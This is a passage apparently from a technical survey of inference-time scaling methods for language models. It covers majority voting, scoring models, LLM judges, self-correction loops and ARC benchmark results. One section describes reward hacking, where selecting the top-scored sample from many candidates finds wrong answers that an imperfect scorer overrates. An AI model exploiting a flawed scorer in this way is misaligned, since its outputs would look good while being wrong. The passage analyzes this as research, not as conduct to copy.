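Accuracy improves quickly on the easier problems because they have a large margin, and it declines slowly on the harder ones, so overall accuracy rises and then falls. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this pattern in real systems and traced it to the mixture of easy and hard questions.

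Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a correct answer rose greatly on a few questions. Both models were barely better than guessing, and a stronger model's most common answer would be right on more questions. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to when to vote. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6%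 for Llama.

### Trained scoring models

A scoring model can choose a correct answer that would lose a vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained selector with voting on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the 32 samples included both correct and wrong answers, the selector chose wrongly 3.1% of the time and voting 24.7%. But arithmetic can check a Countdown solution exactly, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a model can learn to select well.

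Some scoring models, like the one that Cobbe and colleagues trained, give a single score to a whole solution. Others, called process reward models, score each step given the problem and the steps before it. In the apple problem, the wrong answer 49 comes from adding all three numbers, and a process reward model could give a low score to the step "23 plus 20 is 43." Training such a model requires labels for individual steps. These take more work to produce than checking the final answer, but they can identify a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

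To rank whole solutions, the software has to combine their step scores, and the method it uses affects the ranking. Adding up positive scores favors long solutions, for example, while using the lowest score ranks each solution by its weakest step. Step scores can also guide a search over partial answers, as in the experiments of Snell and colleagues. Hariri and colleagues note that if the program drops every partial solution that could have led to the correct answer, further computation on the remaining ones can't recover it.

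Other models can sometimes choose the answer without a trained scorer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models was better than the trained verifiers it tested at choosing among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. The advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers.

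### More samples can fool the scorer

Choosing the highest-scoring sample carries a danger that a simple accept-or-reject check doesn't. Suppose that on some problem 30% of samples are correct and 69.5% are wrong with lower scores, but 0.5% are wrong in a way that earns an even higher score than a correct answer. The selector succeeds if the pool of N samples contains a correct one and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

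0.995^N − 0.695^N.

Accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to 92% with ten, then falls to 61% with 100 and 8% with 512. The first few samples help mostly by adding correct answers to choose from, but with many samples the selector is almost certain to find one of the rare wrong answers that the scorer rates too highly. This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that rely on an imperfect score.

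Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with Llama-3.2-3B and a publicly available scoring model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing by average log-probability had a similar effect in the Qwen results above, where accuracy dropped by almost ten points as the pool grew from one response to 80.

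Scoring models are most reliable on the kind of text they saw in training, so Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracted its prediction error from each score as a penalty. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 81.1% with 512 samples. However, choosing by the penalty alone reached 80.3%, so avoiding unusual responses accounted for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark.

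### Models as judges

A language model can also judge answers without special training. *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this method as a baseline. The model samples several solutions, checks each one, and takes a vote among those it judges correct. If it rejects them all, the vote includes every solution.

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on which model checks the answers. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each math problem four times. When the answers differed, either the small model itself or the larger gpt-oss-120b checked them. Both used the same prompt, which required a verdict on each condition of the problem. In a further test, gpt-oss-120b judged the answers in its own way. JEEBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, uses questions from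 an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, same prompt | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form judgment | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one of four correct | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Checking their own work made the small models less accurate because their likelihood ratio was too low to justify overturning the vote. In a sample of GSM8K problems, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. Overturning a 3–1 vote is therefore worthwhile only if the verifier's ratio is above about 32. Choosing an answer with one vote over an answer with two requires a ratio above about 10. The small models' approval of their own answers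 had a ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K, which is only enough to break a tie, while gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 47.5.

The small models often identified the right evidence but misinterpreted it. In one problem, a girl earns money for mowing the lawn only after the first four times. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted payment for every mowing.

Half of the problems in this experiment were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had already solved while the researchers were building the test, which could make it look like a better checker than it is. But it also beat voting on the unaltered problems, by 2.8 to 6.7 points with the shared prompt. A more serious limitation is that Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the unaltered problems itself. If it scored higher that way, there would be little reason to use it to choose among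 a weaker model's answers.

Larger models also have trouble judging their own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen3-235B gained almost nothing over voting when it scored its own candidates. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 reasoning model, score responses to the 186 competition problems without seeing the reference answers. A randomly chosen correct response outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time when Qwen had written both, and 88% when gpt-oss-20b had. Part of this difference may be because 16% of gpt-oss's high-effort responses reached the length limit, and an unfinished response is easy to recognize as a failure.

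Returning the response with the highest score gave the following results.

| Model that answered | At least one of 80 correct | Chosen response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |

On 8% to 16% of the problems, the samples included a correct answer that the selector failed to return. Even a good verifier may not be worth using when voting already works well. On questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that a verifier from a different model family beat voting by 7.9 points on one benchmark but was 3.3 points worse on another, where voting was already 91% accurate.

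Models that are poor at checking their own answers can be trained to do it better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and that they also got better at judging solutions from other models.

Proofs written in ordinary language are harder for a judge to grade, because there may be no final answer to compare and one gap can invalidate the whole argument. Raw agreement with human graders can be misleading. In the data of *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), only about 30% of proofs pass, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with the humans 71.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

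In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had experts and 20 language models grade them from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with each other with a weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more heavily than small ones. None of the models agreed with the experts that well. The experts gave exactly the same grade only 58% of the time, although 85% of their grades were within one point of each other.

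Some of the errors models make when checking answers come from inconsistency. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models at checking competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. A set of prompts, each aimed at a particular kind of mistake, raised Qwen3.5-35B's performance to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

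## Revising an answer over repeated rounds

When an answer fails a check, software can send it back to the model with the criticism and ask for a better version instead of discarding it. A refinement loop repeats this until the answer passes or the budget runs out.

### The loop step by step

Chen and colleagues build SETS around a loop in which one language model does all the work:

1. Draft. The model solves the problem.
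2. Feedback. In a separate request, the model lists the constraints in the task, checks the draft against each of them and gives a verdict.
3. Stopping rule. The loop ends if the verdict is favorable or if the model has used up its allowed number of revisions.
4. Revision. Otherwise, the model receives the task together with every earlier draft and criticism and writes a new solution. The loop then returns to step 2.

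On the apple problem, the model might draft the answer 27, then correct it to 9 after a check shows that only 3 apples remained after lunch. But if the check misses the mistake, the loop ends with 27. If the model drafts 9 and the check wrongly rejects it, the revision may replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

Feedback can also come from outside the model, for example from failed tests, a proof checker, a person, or the worked examples in an ARC puzzle.

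Loops differ in the text they carry into the next round. SETS carries the full history, while other systems carry only the latest answer, and software often drops or shortens the chain of thought behind it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that carrying only the latest answer worked slightly better than carrying the full history on the 2025 AIME (*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*).

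Loops also differ in which answer they return. The loop in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) returns any attempt that passes the tests, or the last attempt if there are no tests. But the last attempt isn't always the best. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, have the model judge each version eight times and return the one with the most approvals. They break ties in favor of earlier versions, because mistaken criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct solution.

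A poor stopping rule can prevent any revision. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model retries only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted its first answer to each of 300 math questions, so it never retried.

### Two probabilities and a ceiling

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Let c be the probability that a correct answer stays correct, and s the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If a(t) is accuracy after t revisions, the next round keeps a share c of the correct answers and repairs a share s of the wrong ones:

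a(t+1) = c × a(t) + s × (1 − a(t)) = s + (c − s) × a(t).

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, which happens at

ceiling = s / (1 − c + s).

With c = 0.95 and s = 0.2, the ceiling is 80%. At that point the model repairs a fifth of the 20% that are wrong and spoils a twentieth of the 80% that are correct, or four percentage points each. The distance to the ceiling shrinks by the factor c − s in every round, here 0.75, so

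a(t) = ceiling − (c − s)^t × (ceiling − a(0)).

| Revisions | c = 0.95, start at 40% | c = 0.95, start at 90% | c = 1, start at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 86% | 62% |
| 3 | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% | 94% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The accuracy ceiling doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts above it gets worse with every round. Keeping correct answers can matter more than repairing wrong ones. Doubling s, the chance of repairing a wrong answer, from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the ceiling from 80% to 89%. Raising c, the chance of keeping a correct answer, from 0.95 to 0.99 instead raises it from 80% to 95%.

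A perfect checker makes c equal to 1, because the loop stops as soon as the answer is correct. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − s)^t × (1 − a(0)), which has the same form as the coverage formula for independent attempts.

The 100% limit holds only if the model has some chance of repairing every wrong answer. Suppose half of the wrong answers each have a 40% chance of repair per round and the other half have none. The average s is still 0.2 in the first round, but it drops to 0.15 in the second and 0.07 in the fourth as the repairable answers run out. Accuracy that starts at 40% levels off at 70%, even with a perfect checker.

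### How well the formula predicts real loops

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed this theory in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on models that predate the wide use of reasoning models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. They estimated c, s and the starting accuracy from a single revision, then used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted and measured curves lie close together in the charts they present, but they ran only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The model saw only its latest answer in each round, which makes constant probabilities more plausible than in a loop that carries the full history.

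They also changed the starting answers so that Llama-3-8B began at accuracies from 0% to 100%. It ended at the same accuracy each time, as the theory predicts. When they asked "Are you sure?" after each answer on GSM8K, the model changed so many correct answers to wrong ones that its accuracy fell from round to round, toward a limit below its starting accuracy.

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used the same two probabilities to predict where the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, would level off on five math benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of the benchmarks, so it must have averaged about seven on the other two.

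MarkovScale then uses the theory to decide which answers to revise. It estimates the chance that the first answer is correct and keeps that answer if the chance is above the ceiling. Otherwise it has the model revise the answer until the estimated accuracy passes a chosen threshold. The table compares MarkovScale with plain revision, with up to eight rounds for each.

| Benchmark | Plain revision | Tokens | MarkovScale | Tokens |
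|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 4,792 | 93.9% | 4,238 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 21,396 | 95.0% | 17,114 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.5% | 36,780 | 92.5% | 16,220 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 78,432 | 63.3% | 41,192 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 86,568 | 50.0% | 51,991 |

The AIME figures are imprecise, since each test has only 30 questions and the paper elsewhere gives 70.0% for the same setting on AIME 2024. MarkovScale also relies on a separately trained model to score the answers, so its gains don't show what a model can do alone. Picking the highest-scoring of eight independent answers was about as accurate as MarkovScale on four of the five benchmarks.

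The threshold controls how many tokens the last gains in accuracy require. With up to 64 rounds on MATH-500, Wang and colleagues reached 92.6% accuracy with 5,718 tokens per problem, 95.0% with 55,209 and 95.6% with 159,118.

A single loop usually stops after a few rounds, so SETS uses a large budget to run many loops separately and takes a vote among their final answers. Chen and colleagues compared 20 such loops with one loop and with a vote among 100 plain samples, all using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The numbers in parentheses are thousands of output tokens per problem and leave out the input, which is larger for a loop because the model rereads its earlier drafts.

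| Task | Vote of 100 | One loop | SETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 49.9% (35) | 59.5% (4) | 68.5% (48) |
| Meeting planning | 48.8% (56) | 54.1% (5) | 59.6% (63) |
| Predicting test outputs for code | 54.3% (17) | 74.9% (1) | 77.8% (21) |
| MATH-500 | 87.8% (47) | 87.8% (1) | 89.3% (25) |
| Logic puzzles (LiveBench) | 52.2% (46) | 48.0% (2) | 60.7% (30) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32.2% (83) | 23.3% (5) | 33.3% (81) |

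One loop matched or beat voting on four of the six tasks while using less than an eighth as many output tokens. SETS was the most accurate method on all six, though on AIME it led voting by only about one point.

The pattern was similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in thinking mode, which produces a long chain of thought. With a budget of a million output tokens per problem, SETS beat voting on every task, by 0.7 to 10.4 points. This comparison somewhat favors SETS, because the researchers reported each method's score at the settings that did best on the test itself, and SETS had more settings to choose from.

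### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

Early work on methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, suggested in 2023 that models could improve their answers this way. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models often got worse when nobody told them whether their first answer was right. As Mirzaei recounts, they found that many reported gains came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Under that rule, a correct answer is never revised, so accuracy can't fall, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't apply it. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues likewise found that reported gains often depended on reliable outside feedback or other conditions that don't hold in practice.

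Chen and colleagues replied that newer models had become much better at checking and correcting their work. Their measurements show that this ability depends on the task. Two rounds of revision raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 77.1% to 90.1% on trip planning but lowered it from 94.8% to 93.0% on MATH-500. Of the trip plans the model flagged as wrong, 97% were wrong. On MATH-500 the figure was only 15%, so most of the answers it tried to correct were already right.

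Models seem to find it harder to identify their mistakes than to fix them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, math, the humanities and other fields, grading each answer against a checklist of about ten items. When models revised their answers on their own over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, reaching only 31.3%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4%. This feedback revealed the grading criteria, so the second test measured the ability to follow instructions much more than the ability to correct reasoning.

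Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the answer depends on how easily a model can check its work on a given task. They had five models revise their answers once without help, and counted how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These counts are enough to calculate c and s, and the table applies the two-probability formula to some of them. SAT problems ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

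| Model and task | Before | After | c | s | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 82.9% | 99.3% | 57.5% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open answers) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 99.5% | 9.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 85.1% | 96.5% | 25.0% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62.1% | 19.6% | 34% |
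| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 26% |

A model can check a proposed SAT solution clause by clause, and it rarely replaced a correct solution with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced more than half of its correct answers with wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because so many answers were wrong at the start, and some of the corrections were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. The ceilings assume that c and s stay the same in later rounds, which the experiment didn't test.

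The stronger Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved on every task it attempted, but only slightly on BBEH. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct many mistakes during its initial reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that reasoning models gained little from added correction methods, which took a lot of time. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

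So the claim that models can't correct themselves is too strong for 2026 models, at least on tasks where they can check an answer against explicit conditions. But Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer with a single first answer, which used fewer tokens, so their gains don't show that revision was the best use of the extra tokens.

### Revising or starting over

Suppose a perfect checker has rejected an answer, and revising it takes as many tokens as a fresh attempt. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a revision succeeds with probability s, revising is better only if s is greater than p. With p = 0.3, five separate attempts include a correct answer 83% of the time. One attempt followed by up to four revisions succeeds 96% of the time if s = 0.5, but only 54% of the time if s = 0.1. Feedback that locates the mistake raises s, while a tendency to repeat the rejected answer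 lowers it.

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, comparing revision with majority voting at equal numbers of generated tokens. Three rounds of Self-Refine did worse than voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.6 to 6.3 points. A version of Reflexion that always retried did worse by 4.2 to 10.1 points. Seven of these twelve differences were statistically significant. In five of the six combinations, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought. On MATH-500, the largest model scored 66.7% with either method, but Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens and the single chain used 543. Majority voting with 2,627 tokens scored 73.0%.

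These were small models without training in long reasoning, but Gu and colleagues also found separate attempts better for reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and tested three possible explanations for the difference. Revision still did worse when its successive answers were also put to a vote. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't lower accuracy, so the longer input wasn't the cause either. The best explanation was that the models explored less once they could see an earlier answer. For example, on one AIME question whose correct answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with almost the same wording.

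Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, though, and the models spent fewer thinking tokens on each revision, so the gap could be smaller at equal tokens. Better feedback also helped revision, which caught up with separate attempts for two of the three models when the researchers showed them every test they had failed, including those normally hidden.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models under a fixed token limit, using either three to nine successive steps or the same number of separate attempts. The successive steps scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six successive steps and 30.0% with six separate attempts.

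The limit of 4,096 tokens per step may explain much of this. A hard AIME problem can take far more reasoning than that, and a model that ran out of tokens could continue in the next step, whereas each separate attempt had to start over. Consistent with this explanation, the median gain was about 17 points on AIME but only 2.5 on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions probably need less reasoning. If the explanation is right, the experiment mostly shows the benefit of a longer chain of thought, rather than of revising a finished answer.

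Stronger evidence for revision comes from a model trained to do it. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 36-billion-parameter model to judge whether programs were correct, using about 160,000 labeled examples, and then trained it on the full process of writing, checking and revising programs. On 456 hard competition problems, the model solved about 34% with a single attempt of 60,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, it solved about 49% by revising and about 45% by making separate attempts. When revising, the model started each round from a specific criticism of the previous program, whereas with separate attempts it used its verdicts only to choose which program to submit.

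The type of answer matters too. In the SETS experiments, a single loop did best against voting on planning tasks and on predicting test outputs. A model can check a travel plan's conditions one by one, but voting works poorly because two plans that differ in one detail count as different answers. AIME answers are whole numbers, so correct solutions give the same number and voting can count them together, while checking a solution may take as much work as solving the problem again. Harder problems seem to favor separate attempts. Gu and colleagues found that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate attempts had their largest advantage on the hardest programming problems, as Snell and colleagues had expected.

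With a large token budget, a model can combine revision with multiple attempts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy from revision alone leveled off at about 55% after some 500,000 tokens. Running 16 loops of up to 16 rounds each raised it to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary and revises from that. On AIME 2024, this method scored 90.6% with 442,000 tokens per problem, compared with 90.4% for sequential revision. Only 172,000 of its tokens had to be generated one after another, so the answer could arrive much sooner.

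## Proposing and testing hypotheses on rule-finding puzzles

Revision works best when the feedback is reliable and specific. Puzzles that ask a solver to find a hidden rule from a few examples provide such feedback without an answer key, because the solver can test any proposed rule on the examples. The best-known collection of these puzzles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

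### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input is a black grid with a small colored shape, and the output is two copies of the shape side by side. Other rules involve counting objects or transforming them geometrically.

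A proposed rule, or hypothesis, is easy to test once a model has written it as a program. Software runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. Any mismatch shows that the program is wrong. But the examples are an imperfect verifier, because several rules can fit the same few examples, so a program that reproduces them all may still be wrong.

ARC is also useful for studying inference scaling because its organizers track cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different effort settings. The lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

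ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules that take more steps to work out. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with games. To limit memorization, ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks that it doesn't publish.

### Hypothesis Search in 2023

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, had GPT-4 solve ARC puzzles in five steps:

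1. GPT-4 reads the example grids as text and writes 64 hypotheses in plain English.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 hypotheses into 8.
3. GPT-4 writes 8 Python programs for each remaining hypothesis.
4. Software runs these 64 programs on the examples. If one reproduces every output, the software applies it to the new grid.
5. If none does, GPT-4 sees the error messages and wrong outputs and revises the programs, for up to three rounds. If all the programs still fail, the software uses the one that gets the most examples right.

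Without the second step, GPT-4 would have to write 512 programs per puzzle. The researchers compared several variants on 100 randomly chosen puzzles from ARC's public training set.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the output grid directly | 17% |
| 64 programs, no hypotheses | 23% |
| 8 hypotheses condensed from 64 | 30% |
| A person picks a correct hypothesis from the 64 | 33% |
| People write the hypothesis | 45% |

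In the variant with human-selected hypotheses, GPT-4 solved 33 of the 100 puzzles. It failed on 51 because none of its 64 hypotheses was correct, and on the other 16 because it couldn't turn a correct hypothesis into a correct program. Programming was a serious bottleneck too, since GPT-4 solved only 45 puzzles when people supplied a rule for every one.

Choosing among programs was much less of a problem. Wang and colleagues found that if a program reproduced every example, it almost always gave the correct output for the new grid too.

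The next table shows how accuracy rose with rounds of feedback.

| Source of hypotheses | No feedback | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed by GPT-4 | 24% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Selected by a person | 26% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Written by people | 38% | 44% | 45% | 45% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Before any feedback, 64 programs based on condensed hypotheses did hardly better than 64 programs written without hypotheses (24% against 23%). Most of the seven-point advantage in the first table therefore came from revising the programs, which also used more tokens. When a person chose the hypothesis, only 8 programs per puzzle were needed to reach 26%. With 100 puzzles, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

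Running the code mattered a great deal. GPT-4 scored 19% when it had to apply hypotheses itself, without a program, even when people had written them.

Hypothesis Search used feedback only to revise the programs, so if all eight hypotheses were wrong, the model had no step for reconsidering them. Later systems revised the rule itself. ARC Prize (2025) describes one by J. Berman that repeatedly generates solutions in plain English, tests them on the examples and improves them. Another, by E. Pang, does the same with Python programs and builds a library of reusable parts.

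### More samples from o3

Making language models larger did little by itself to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o, and in December 2024 an early version of o3, called o3-preview, did much better than o1. ARC Prize tested o3-preview on 100 semi-private tasks at two levels of compute.

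| Samples per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both rows, so the larger budget went to more samples of the same length, not to longer reasoning. Using 170 times as many tokens roughly halved the share of unsolved tasks, a drop of about five percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for and selected its answers.

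The token counts are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because ARC Prize has changed its assumed price per token more than once. It now uses the $80 per million tokens charged for o3-pro, a later product, so costs in older accounts differ. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

Comparing the two rows isolates the effect of more samples fairly well, but comparing them with earlier models doesn't, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training set and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC, used less inference compute, and was adapted for chat and image input. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. Nobody can tell how much of the drop from o3-preview's 75.7%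 came from each change.

On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 could rarely find the rule, and roughly doubling the spending helped little. It scored 1.9% at low effort, for $1.22 per task, and 2.9% at medium effort, for $2.52 per task.

### Refinement loops around the same model

Many of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 came from software that called an existing model repeatedly. The AI company Poetiq built the most successful version. Its software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). It then combines several independent runs. The method resembles Hypothesis Search but uses a far stronger model.

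ARC Prize compared two models with and without the loop. Poetiq supplied the figures for the loop with Claude Opus 4.5, which are approximate.

| Model | Alone | Cost per task | With Poetiq's loop | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | about 54% | about $60 |

Each row uses the same model, so a better model can't explain the improvement. But the loop costs 38 times as much for Gemini and about 27 times as much for Claude. A fairer test would spend the same $31 on independent attempts by Gemini 3 Pro, then take a vote or choose an attempt that fits the examples. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 23-point gain comes from more tokens and how much from the loop's design. The design probably matters, because running a program on the examples provides feedback that the model can't get by rereading its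 own answer.

More reasoning isn't always necessary, even on these puzzles. ARC Prize describes one task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

In late December 2025, Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, for less than $8 per task. This was higher than the loop's score with Gemini, at about a quarter of the cost. However, Poetiq had also adjusted its prompt and code, and models tend to score higher on public tasks, which may have appeared in their training data. Poetiq thought the highest effort setting was probably cheaper than the one below it because the model reached correct answers sooner.

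### Better models and the 2026 contest

Since then, better models have reduced the cost of a given score far more than any refinement of the search. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model from July 2026 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents per task. The model slightly outscored the 1,024-sample run of o3-preview at about 1/200,000 of the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 61.4% for four cents, while less than a year earlier Poetiq's loop had needed $31 to score 54%.

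Extra reasoning still helped this model, especially on the harder benchmark. Going from low to maximum effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 89% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 46% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, the best models had little room to improve on either benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest on Kaggle, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about $0.20 per task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning entry relied heavily on artificially generated training puzzles and on test-time training, in which the system adjusts its weights while working on the test puzzles. Test-time training is also a form of inference scaling, but it uses much of the extra compute for training steps instead of written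 reasoning.

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize. Larger budgets can't explain much of the improvement over 2025, because ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, which is only twice what the 2025 winner spent.

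Better engineering can produce more tokens on the same hardware, within the same compute limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs separately, and another model call inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics chips, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights at three bits each. A small helper model sped up text generation, and one of the selected submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of these choices, not to any one of them.

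### Testing hypotheses by acting

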